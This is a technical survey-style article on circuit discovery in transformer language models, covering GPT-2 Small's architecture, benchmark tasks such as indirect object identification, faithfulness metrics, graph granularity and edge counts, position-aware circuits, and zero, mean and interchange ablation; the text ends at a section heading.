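# Circuit discovery in transformer language models: objectives, sparsity constraints and the choice of node granularity

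## Language models, tasks and the idea of a circuit

Circuit discovery is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by their internal operations and not by their inputs and outputs alone. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a trained language model, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and looks for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that still produces this behaviour when uninformative values replace everything else.

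*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the study of circuits from image classifiers around 2020 to language models soon afterwards. Much of the work on language models concerns GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers use it because it is tiny by 2026 standards, which makes it practical to disable its parts one after another and record what happens to the output.

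### From tokens to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Frequent strings have their own token, and rarer ones are split into several. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) points out that GPT-2 treats the year 1700 as one token but splits a less common year such as 1732 into "17" and "32".

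For any text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: if $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, then

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising all the logits by the same amount leaves every probability as it was, so only the gaps between logits matter.

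GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It starts by replacing each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. Twelve blocks follow in GPT-2 Small, each consisting of an attention layer and then an MLP layer. Circuit research mostly describes this machinery in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who put the residual stream at the centre. At each token position, the residual stream is a running sum of vectors: every layer takes the current sum as its input and adds its own output. Counting attention and MLP layers separately, and writing $h_i$ for the sum before layer $i$ and $f_i$ for what that layer computes,

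$$h_{i+1} = h_i + f_i(h_i).$$

The input to any layer is the original token vector plus the output of every earlier layer. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, complicates the arithmetic a little.) Each layer adds to this sum rather than overwriting it, although a layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. Circuit discovery depends on this additive structure, which lets an experimenter change one term of the sum while leaving the others alone, and directly connects components in early layers to components in late ones.

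Attention layers move information between token positions. Each attention layer in GPT-2 Small has twelve attention heads, for a total of 144 in the model. The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream separately. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones, extracts a vector from each, and outputs the weighted sum. A head "attends" to the positions with large weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key calculations, which determine where a head attends, are separable from the value and output calculations, which determine what information it moves.

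An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time, so information about earlier words can reach it only through attention heads. The layer multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits.

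### Where the idea of a circuit comes from

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced circuits in *Zoom In*, a study of the image classification network InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that the basic units of a network are features, meaning directions in a layer's activation space, often single neurons; that weights connect features into circuits; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them, and tried to read its function directly from the weights. For example, one neuron responds to cars, and its incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

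The same car detector shows why single neurons are awkward units. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for the claim about different networks, and they thought that circuit research could survive if the claim proved false. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), however, hold in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that without such regularity, trying to understand large models would be all but hopeless. Olah and colleagues' view seems right for a circuit found in one model on one task, because the finding can be true of GPT-2 Small whether or not it holds in other models.

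Elhage and colleagues applied the programme to transformers, but only to toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They reported having had much less success in understanding MLP layers. Their best-known finding is the induction head. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. In these models the mechanism needs two layers, because the induction head relies on a head in the first layer that has marked B as the token after A.

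In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) brought the idea of a circuit to a real language model and changed its meaning. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Their nodes were whole attention heads, which they noted were coarser than the features of Olah and colleagues. In this usage, a node is any unit of computation that the researcher keeps or removes as a whole, and an edge is the contribution of one node's output to a later node's input. The usual coarse nodes, attention heads and whole MLP layers, are called components.

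The standard of proof for a circuit also changed. Olah and colleagues supported their claims about circuits largely by interpreting the weights. Since Wang and colleagues' work, researchers have usually tested a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour.

### Three tasks and their corrupted prompts

Researchers disable part of a model by replacing its activations, usually with activations from a second prompt. The original, or clean, prompt poses the task, and the second, or corrupted, prompt is a slightly altered version that calls for a different answer. Because the two prompts share most of their words and their grammar, the model's activations on them should differ mainly in what is relevant to the answer. Three tasks recur in the literature.

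| Task | Clean prompt | Expected next token | Corrupted prompt | Expected next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or higher | "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17" | 02 or higher |
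| Gendered pronouns | "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" | he | "That person is a really great friend, isn't" | no gender given |

The table's corrupted prompt for indirect objects follows *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which replaces the second mention of the subject with the other name. Wang and colleagues instead used three unrelated names, so that Alice and Bob go to the store, Charlie hands over the drink, and there is no obvious recipient. In Zhang and Nanda's version, a name still occurs twice, so a component that signalled only the presence of a repeated name would behave the same on the original and corrupted prompts and look irrelevant. The three-name version removes the repetition and would reveal that component's role. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends trying a range of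 corrupted prompts.

In the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues set the start year in the corrupted input to 01 so that components that normally help the model answer correctly would favour wrong answers. A component that normally favours years above 32 would instead favour years above 01, making the wrong years from 02 to 32 more probable. Their circuit consists of seven attention heads, which attend to the start year, and the last four MLP layers, which raise the probability of later years.

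The pronoun task comes from Mathwin and colleagues (2023). Its original corrupted prompt does not indicate gender, but *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) swaps in another name from the dataset, which may or may not change the pronoun.

### Two measures of the output

Comparing a circuit with the full model requires a number. The simplest is the logit difference, the score of the right answer $r$ minus that of a chosen wrong answer $r'$:

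$$\mathrm{LD}(r, r') = z_r - z_{r'} = \log \frac{P(r)}{P(r')}.$$

The second equality follows from the softmax formula. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 indirect-object prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. The correct name was more probable than the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts, but its average probability was only 49%, because much of the rest went to tokens that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The most likely reason for the lower figure is stricter scoring that requires the correct name to be more probable than every other token, not just the wrong name.

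KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) takes in every token. If $P$ is the full model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ the circuit's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.6 and John 0.1, while a circuit gives them 0.3 and 0.05 and divides the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions as the full model. The odds are six to one in both cases, so the logit difference is the same. But the KL divergence is about 0.25, because the circuit has moved 0.35 of the probability to other tokens.

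The greater-than task has many right answers, so Hanna and colleagues used the probability difference, which is the total probability of the years after the start year minus that of the remaining two-digit years. The full model scored 81.7%. When only their circuit received the clean input, the score was 72.7%, about nine tenths as much. It fell to −36.6% when everything except the circuit received the clean input.

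### The hand-made circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand, working backwards from the logits. They looked for the heads with the largest direct effect on the logit difference, then for the heads that influence those, and so on. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Together they carry out a procedure a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

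Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition. Induction heads, with input from previous token heads, provide the same signal through a separate path. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that the three name mover heads give to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the correct name, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

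The remaining class, backup name mover heads, was unexpected. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

Calling a circuit sparse means little without saying what was counted. This circuit contains 18% of the model's heads, but most of them matter only at particular positions in the sentence, and Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. A later edge-by-edge version, which also includes the MLP layers, has 1,041 of roughly 32,000 edges, or about 3%.

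With everything outside the circuit disabled, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. They did when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. A closer match to the full model evidently does not mean that a circuit is more complete, since a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the fuller circuit, but failed the removal tests more easily.

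A test on altered prompts gives better evidence that the explanation is at least partly right. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. With an added sentence in which Mary has a good day, the model preferred John on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%, whereas an extra mention of John did no harm. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLP layers running throughout, and the model cannot do the task without them, so the explanation covers only what the attention heads contribute.

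### The three-step workflow

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that studies of this kind follow the same course. Researchers:

1. choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric for how well the model performs;
2. choose the granularity, that is, how finely to divide the model into nodes;
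3. patch activations repeatedly, removing every node and edge that the behaviour turns out not to need.

Patching an activation means overwriting it during a run of the model with a value from elsewhere, typically from the run on the corrupted prompt. If patching a node or edge barely changes the metric, researchers can leave it out of the circuit. They usually start at the output, keep the connections that matter, and then examine the nodes those connections come from. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Once only the needed parts remain, researchers still have to work out what each one does, and they often repeat the whole procedure with other prompts or other nodes.

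Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC and left the first two to the researcher. The pronoun task shows how much the second step can matter. The graph for that task had separate nodes for several token positions, and in the circuit ACDC found, MLP layer 7 at the word "is" had more incoming connections than any other node. The model apparently gathers information about the person at this word, which does not indicate gender. A graph with one node per MLP layer for all positions could not have revealed this.

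## The computational graph and what counts as a node

A computational graph represents a calculation as nodes joined by arrows, with no cycles. Each node computes a result from its inputs and passes it along its outgoing arrows. A transformer can be represented by many such graphs, with nodes as large as whole layers or as small as single neurons, and all of them produce the same outputs. Conmy and colleagues require only that the connections match what the model computes, and they note that several graphs meet this requirement. The choice of graph limits what circuit discovery can find, because a circuit is a subgraph and cannot contain a distinction that the full graph lacks.

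### The input to a node as a sum

Let $y_0$ be the vector that encodes a token and its position, and let $y_i$ be the output of layer $i$. Bhaskar and colleagues write out the residual stream's running sum in full, which makes each layer's dependence on all earlier outputs visible:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big).$$

The third layer's input is $y_0 + y_1 + y_2$, where $y_1$ is the first layer's unmodified output. The first layer therefore affects the third directly, through the term $y_1$, and indirectly, because the second layer computed $y_2$ from a sum that contained $y_1$. The graph represents the direct effect as an edge from layer 1 to layer 3 and the indirect effect as a path through layer 2. An experimenter can replace $y_1$ with another vector $\tilde{y}_1$ in the third layer's input alone, so that the third layer receives $y_0 + \tilde{y}_1 + y_2$ while the second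 layer still receives $y_0 + y_1$. If each layer overwrote its input, the third layer would receive only $y_2$, and there would be no direct term to replace.

The model's own code keeps only the running total of earlier outputs. A program that edits individual terms in that total has to store each output separately, which takes more memory.

Suppose an earlier component computes a vector $r$ and writes $W_O r$ to the residual stream, and a later component reads the stream through a matrix $W_I$. The earlier component then contributes $W_I W_O r$ to what the later one reads. Elhage and colleagues describe the product $W_I W_O$ as "virtual weights" that directly connect the two components, however many layers lie between them. Later heads can therefore recover information from many layers back, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) relies on this property to explain how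 models keep track of what characters in a story believe. The product can also be close to zero, because a head in GPT-2 Small writes to only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions and a later head may read from quite different ones.

An edge in the graph is thus only a place where influence could pass. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the term "potential connectivity" when the directions one component writes match those another reads, whether or not the model uses the match on any input. It reserves "edge" for pairs of heads whose match stands out statistically. Circuit discovery uses the word more loosely. Every node has an edge to every later node, and the search must find which of these edges a task needs.

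The residual stream is a sum that is especially easy to decompose at the end of the model. The unembedding matrix has one column $u_t$ for each token $t$. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes how, in a transformer with only attention heads, the logit of $t$ is the dot product of $u_t$ and the final residual stream. A head with output $y_h$ therefore contributes $u_t \cdot y_h$ to the logit.

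Elsewhere the inputs add up but their effects do not, because a softmax or an MLP's nonlinear function comes after the sum. Layer normalisation also divides by the size of the whole sum, so replacing one term slightly rescales all the others. Cancellation can also make an edge look important when it normally makes no difference. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the residual stream by writing the negative of an earlier output. If component 5 writes $-y_2$, a later node receives both $y_2$ and $-y_2$, which cancel. Replacing only the edge from component 2 leaves $-y_2$ with nothing to cancel it.

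*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares three equivalent ways to draw a transformer as a graph. In the residual drawing, components read from and add to one shared stream, so a change to one component's output reaches everything after it. The factorized drawing is the graph described above, in which an experimenter can change a component's output for a single recipient. The "treeified" drawing separates every complete path from input to output, which quickly becomes unmanageable. Within one block of GPT-2 Small, a path goes through one of twelve heads or past all of them, and then through the MLP layer or past it. That gives 26 options per block and $26^{12}$, or roughly $10^{17}$, paths through the model's 12 blocks. Circuit discovery mostly uses the factorized drawing.

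The meaning of an edge depends on which other components count as nodes. In Wang and colleagues' graph of attention heads, the MLP layers are part of the connections, as Miller and colleagues note, so an edge from one head to another includes any influence that passes through an MLP layer on the way. In a graph with MLP nodes, the edge between the same two heads includes only the first head's direct influence on the second.

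### Four nodes for one attention head

At each token position, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, a head reads the residual streams of that position and all earlier ones but writes only to the current one. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ when it reaches the head. To produce its output at position $i$, the head goes through four steps:

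1. It computes a query from the current position, $q_i = W_Q x_i$.
2. It computes a key for the current and every earlier position, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and compares each with the query. The attention weights are $a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\big)$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. It computes a value for each of these positions, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
4. It adds up the values according to the weights and writes the result, $W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$, to the residual stream at position $i$.

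In the ordinary model, the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ all receive the same summed vector. Conmy and colleagues, and Bhaskar and colleagues after them, give each matrix its own copy, so the head becomes four linked nodes for the query, key, value and output. The query, key and value nodes each have an incoming edge from every earlier node. They feed the output node, which is the only one of the four with edges to later nodes. Until someone edits an edge, the three copies are identical and the model behaves as before.

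An edge into a head's query node affects which keys the query at the current position matches. An edge into the key node affects how well each position that could receive attention matches that query. An edge into the value node affects what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

Query and key edges depend on each other. Each side of the product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a sum over earlier outputs, so the product expands into one term for every pair of them:

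$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \sum_b \big(W_Q\, y_{a,i}\big) \cdot \big(W_K\, y_{b,j}\big),$$

where $y_{a,i}$ is the output of component $a$ at position $i$. What component $b$ supplies through the key matters only if some component supplies a matching query, so the same key edge can be vital on one prompt and idle on another. Value edges behave more simply. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a plain sum over them. Elhage and colleagues use this fact to simplify attention-only models: they record the attention weights in one run and impose them in a second, in which the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

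Induction heads show why it is useful to split a head's input into query, key and value. Suppose a text contains "Potter" and later "Pot", and the model should now predict "ter". At "ter" in the first word, a previous-token head in the first layer has written that the preceding token was "Pot". In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Pot" forms a query for "Pot", which matches the key at "ter" because that key contains what the previous-token head wrote. The induction head then copies the value at that position, which comes from the token "ter" itself. The previous-token head therefore affects the induction head only through the key. If it acted through the value instead, the induction head would copy "Pot" and predict the wrong token. A graph with one merged input per head would show the same edge in both cases.

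Elhage and colleagues support this account with two kinds of evidence. First, they used the weights of a two-layer model to score how strongly each second-layer head reads the output of each first-layer head through its query, key and value. They found substantial links only through keys, all from a single first-layer head, but later reported that a software bug had affected the figure with these scores. Second, they fixed all attention weights and removed every contribution that passes through the values of two heads in succession, and the model's loss barely changed. This second test doesn't rely on the affected scores, but it covers only links through values.

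A component can also affect an attention head only through that head's query. The S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit influence the name movers this way, because they write to the position where the name movers form their queries.

An MLP layer needs no such division because it has a single input matrix, and so one input and one output. Researchers who want to study the computation within the layer have to use neurons or learned features as nodes.

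### Counting the edges of GPT-2 Small

With each head as a single node, GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the embedding that starts the residual stream and the output that produces the logits. With four nodes per head, it would have 590. The number of edges is the total number of sources across all inputs. If the blocks are numbered $\ell = 0, 1, \dots, 11$, each input of a head in block $\ell$ has $1 + 13\ell$ sources, which are the embedding and the 13 components of each earlier block. Heads in the same block work in parallel and have no edges to one another. The MLP layer runs after the heads in its block and receives their outputs too, so it has $13 + 13\ell$ sources. The output node receives an edge from each of the other 157 nodes.

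| Receiving nodes | Edges, query, key and value separate | Edges, inputs merged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | $3 \times 12 \times \sum_\ell (1+13\ell) = 31{,}320$ | $12 \times \sum_\ell (1+13\ell) = 10{,}440$ |
| MLP layers | $\sum_\ell (13+13\ell) = 1{,}014$ | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| **Total** | **32,491** | **11,611** |

For a model with $L$ blocks, $H$ heads per block and $m$ inputs per head, the same sum gives

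$$E = (mH+1)\left[eL + (H+1)\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\right] + HL + L(H+1) + e,$$

where $e$ is 1 if the embedding counts as a source and 0 if it does not. Since the number of blocks enters as a square, and so does the number of heads, the graph grows much faster than the list of components. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 40 blocks of 40 heads, has about ten times as many components as GPT-2 Small but over a hundred times as many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues give its total as 3,872,820, which is exactly what the formula yields for $m = 3$ and $e = 0$, that is, with the edges from the embedding left out. Including them adds 4,841 edges and makes 3,877,661. That agrees with the rounded figure of 3.88 million elsewhere in the same paper.

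Published counts for GPT-2 Small also disagree slightly. Conmy and colleagues give 32,923 edges, 432 more than the table, because their software counts the three links inside each of the 144 heads as edges. Miller and colleagues leave these links out and confirm that the underlying graphs are equivalent. Conmy and colleagues also count the internal links in a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer, where their total of 305 edges consists of 240 into the heads, 17 into the output and 48 inside the heads.

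The counting convention also affects the size of circuits. The hand-made circuit for indirect objects has 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version but 963 in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The difference of 78 is three edges for each of the circuit's 26 heads, and it matters only if someone divides one paper's count by the other's total. Merging each head's query, key and value inputs makes a larger difference. Conmy and colleagues did this for one of their runs on indirect objects, which then took only eight minutes on a single graphics processor, but the resulting circuit shows only which heads are connected, not through which input.

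### Circuits of nodes and circuits of edges

A researcher can specify a circuit as a set of nodes or as a set of edges. To run a node circuit, one replaces the output of every node outside it. The kept nodes still receive everything that other kept nodes send them, so a node circuit is equivalent to the edge circuit that contains all the edges among its nodes. An edge circuit can also keep the same nodes but drop some of the edges between them.

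As a graph, the induction mechanism has four nodes: the embedding, the previous-token head, the induction head and the output. There are twelve possible edges: three from the embedding to each head, three from the previous-token head to the induction head, and one to the output from each of the other nodes. An idealised version of the mechanism needs seven. The previous-token head takes its query, key and value from the embedding. The induction head takes its query and value from the embedding and its key from the previous-token head, then writes to the output. A node circuit with these two heads must also include the other five edges, among them the misleading one from the previous-token head to the induction head's value. The list of nodes therefore doesn't distinguish this mechanism from another that uses the same heads with different wiring. Geng and colleagues specify circuits by their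 edges for most of their tasks for this reason.

Miller and colleagues observe that an unimportant edge can also connect two important nodes. For example, the previous-token head and the induction head are both essential, but the value edge between them does not contribute to the task. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC, which tests edges, with two older methods that score nodes. They converted the node results to edges by including every edge between two nodes with high enough scores. Miller and colleagues object that this conversion may prevent the older methods from ranking the edges correctly, however well they score the nodes.

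Converting a node-level test to edges also takes care. Geng and colleagues used InterpBench, a collection of small, partly synthetic models with known mechanisms. Its own test keeps or replaces whole nodes, so reproducing it with edges required keeping every outgoing edge of each retained node. Keeping only the edges in the benchmark's description could lose contributions that the node-level test preserves.

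Translating a circuit that researchers described by hand into edges can require judgement. In Hanna and colleagues' circuit for the greater-than task, all earlier layers feed the queries of the middle attention heads. These connections would have made up more than half of the circuit's edges, so Conmy and colleagues compromised by keeping only those from the early MLP layers. Their version has 262 edges, a count that depends partly on this choice.

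The docstring task gives some idea of how much the connections between nodes can matter. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak studied how a four-layer, attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's docstring, and identified eight main heads by hand. Conmy and colleagues later compared several circuits for this task in a graph of 1,377 edges.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from full model | Mean logit difference |
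|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-made circuit with specified edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, searching by logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested the 37 edges but lacked the software to test them. These edges evidently omit connections that the model needs, because the hand-made circuit has a negative logit difference, which means it favours wrong answers. Yet the 98 edges that ACDC selected did better on both logit difference and KL divergence than the eight heads with all 464 connections. ACDC could add other heads, so the improvement does not come from wiring alone. Its search favoured circuits with a high logit difference but did not target KL divergence.

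An edge circuit is a more specific hypothesis than a node circuit, so it needs a more specific test. Wang and colleagues described which heads feed which, but they tested their circuit by replacing whole nodes, which gives the same result for any wiring among the same heads. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit specified by edges should be tested on edges, and a circuit specified at certain token positions should be tested at those positions.

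### Separate nodes for each token position

In all the edge counts so far, one node stands for a head or MLP layer at every position in the prompt, so a circuit includes a component at every position or at none. Heimersheim and Janiak found a head in the docstring model, the fifth in the second layer, that does two different jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC could not have discovered this in their graph. They merged the positions because long prompts would have made the experiments much slower. Choosing positions by hand may leave out important ones. When Miller and colleagues restricted the docstring circuit to the positions that its discoverers had specified, it scored low, which suggests that the same heads also do significant work at other positions.

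*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) identifies two errors that arise when a method scores each edge by summing its estimated effects over all positions. The first is cancellation. An edge that scores 8 at one position and −7 at another has a total of 1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 elsewhere. The second is overestimation. An edge that scores 1 at each of fifteen positions has a total of 15, so it outranks an edge that scores 10 at the only position where it matters.

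To see how often this happens, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task in different ways. For cancellation, they compared a ranking that lets positive and negative scores offset each other across positions with one that sums absolute values. The two disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. For overestimation, they compared summing the absolute scores over positions with taking the largest, and these rankings disagreed on 17.5%. The choice of prompts alone would cause some disagreement, so they also applied a single ranking method to different subsets of the data, which gave differences of 3.9% and 3.6%. Merging positions therefore affects which edges look most important, although more than four fifths of the top edges stay the same.

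When each position has its own nodes, the edges described so far run within a single position, because every position has its own residual stream. Information passes from one position to another only inside attention heads, so the graph needs new edges there. For each pair of positions $t' \le t$, Haklay and colleagues connect a head at $t'$ to the same head at $t$ through three edges, one each for the key at $t'$, the value at $t'$ and the query at $t$. To estimate the importance of such an edge, they recompute the head's output with only that vector taken from the corrupted prompt, then estimate how much the change in output would shift the model's answer.

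This makes the graph much larger. A greater-than prompt of twelve tokens has $12 \times 32{,}491 = 389{,}892$ edges within positions. There are also three edges for each combination of the 144 heads and 78 pairs of positions, which adds 33,696 edges and brings the total to about 424,000. For the somewhat longer indirect-object prompts, Haklay and colleagues report an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and almost 26 million in Llama-3-8B.

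Position nodes also require aligned prompts, because researchers average scores over hundreds of prompts, and the average is meaningful only if a given position plays the same role in each. The greater-than prompts all follow one template and have the same number of tokens, so the eighth token is always the second half of the start year. Most datasets are less regular. One prompt may have "war" where another has "Black Plague", which puts every later token at a different position.

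Haklay and colleagues address this with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" both fill the span "Subject". The method scores the edges between each prompt's real tokens, sums the scores of all edges that connect the same two components in the same two spans, and averages the sums over the prompts. It then builds the circuit in an abstract graph that treats every span as one position. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, it maps each abstract edge back to all the corresponding edges between real tokens. Positions within a span remain merged, so summing can still cause the same errors on a smaller scale.

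The choice of spans therefore affects the circuit. Haklay and colleagues wrote some schemas by hand and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others from example prompts. For the greater-than task, Claude at first put the whole start year into one span, merging the century with the last two digits that GPT-2 has to compare, and the resulting small circuits were less faithful than those from the human schema. When Claude also had information on which tokens most influenced GPT-2's answer, it separated the two halves of the year, as the human schema did, and faithfulness no longer differed significantly between the two schemas. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the human one, which researchers had designed around GPT-2 Small.

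On the tasks tested, circuits with position nodes reproduced the full model's top answer at much smaller sizes than circuits without them. On the greater-than task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Part of this advantage comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit without position nodes has to include each of its edges at all twelve tokens. This can explain a factor of about twelve but not several orders of magnitude, so most of the omitted edges must have been unnecessary at most positions.

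A schema cannot handle prompts whose spans come in a different order, because attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones and some edges would have to change direction. In the indirect-object dataset, "Mary" comes before "John" in about half of the prompts and after it in the others, so Haklay and colleagues split the dataset in two and searched for a circuit in each part. A single schema could cover both orders only by placing the two names in one span, and the circuit could then no longer distinguish the name the model should output from the one it should avoid.

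## What it means to remove part of a model

A circuit is a list of nodes or edges, and a list does not produce an output. Every later part of a transformer receives a sum of vectors from the earlier parts, so an experimenter who wants to run the circuit alone must put something in place of whatever it leaves out. If $a_i$ is the activation of part $i$ and $\tilde a_i$ is its replacement, the output of circuit $C$ on prompt $x$ is

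$$C(x) = M\big(x \,\big|\, a_i = \tilde a_i \text{ for every } i \notin C\big),$$

where $M$ is the full model. The same circuit can therefore be faithful under one replacement and unfaithful under another. Researchers mainly use four kinds, where $D$ is a chosen set of prompts:

| Ablation | Replacement $\tilde a_i$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Can the circuit do the task if the rest contributes nothing at all? |
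| Mean | the average of $a_i(x')$ over prompts $x'$ in $D$ | Can it do the task if the rest contributes only what is typical of $D$? |
| Interchange | $a_i(x')$ for one other prompt $x'$ | Does it carry the information that distinguishes $x$ from $x'$? |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage over $D$ | How well could the model do if the rest carried no information about $x$? |

### Zero and mean ablation

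Suppose a component outputs 10 on prompts with one answer and 12 on prompts with the other. Zero ablation, which sets the output to 0, removes the difference that carries information about the answer. But it also lowers the input to later nodes by about 11, to a level the model may never have run with. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later nodes may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset. They also got noisy results with zero ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zeros typically fall outside a network's normal range of activations unless its training included randomly skipping layers.

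Zero ablation also tends to produce larger circuits, because components that supply only a constant have to be kept. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation to preserve performance. The larger circuit is a drawback if the constant is incidental, but it is the right result if the goal is to find everything the model needs to produce a behaviour from scratch. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main tests, though it notes that zero is arbitrary and repeats the tests with mean ablation as a check.

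Mean ablation replaces both 10 and 12 with 11. Later nodes still receive their usual offset, but the value no longer differs between the two answers. The information that remains depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts, because an average over the indirect-object prompts would still have contained the information that a name occurs twice. They also took a separate mean for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

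Mean ablation can replace an activation with a value the model never produces. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the others, and a later node squares that output. The node normally computes 1 on every prompt, but mean ablation gives it an input of 0, so it computes 0. Replacing the activation with one from another prompt still gives 1. A function of an average generally differs from the average of the function's values, which is why *The Hydra Effect* warns against treating the two methods as equivalent.

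### Interchange ablation

Interchange ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes when the model runs on a second prompt. This prompt can be a random one from the same task or, more often in circuit discovery, a corrupted version paired with the clean prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for this method in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, which is that each component only takes values it would actually produce on some input. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that a search using zeros or means might find a new way to solve the task with the remaining parts. A corrupted prompt, they argue, actively supports a different answer, so the circuit has to contain the components that tell the two answers apart.

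Activations that are each realistic can still conflict when combined. With the three-name prompts, the heads inside the circuit carry information about Mary and John, while everything outside carries information about Alice, Bob and Charlie. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of such a replacement. Deletion removes what the component had computed about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give later layers contradictory inputs. Both lower the score, but only deletion measures how much the component mattered. They also point out that researchers must construct a suitable corrupted prompt for each task, and that this prompt shares so many words with the clean one that it may leak useful information.

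### An edge that matters only under zero ablation

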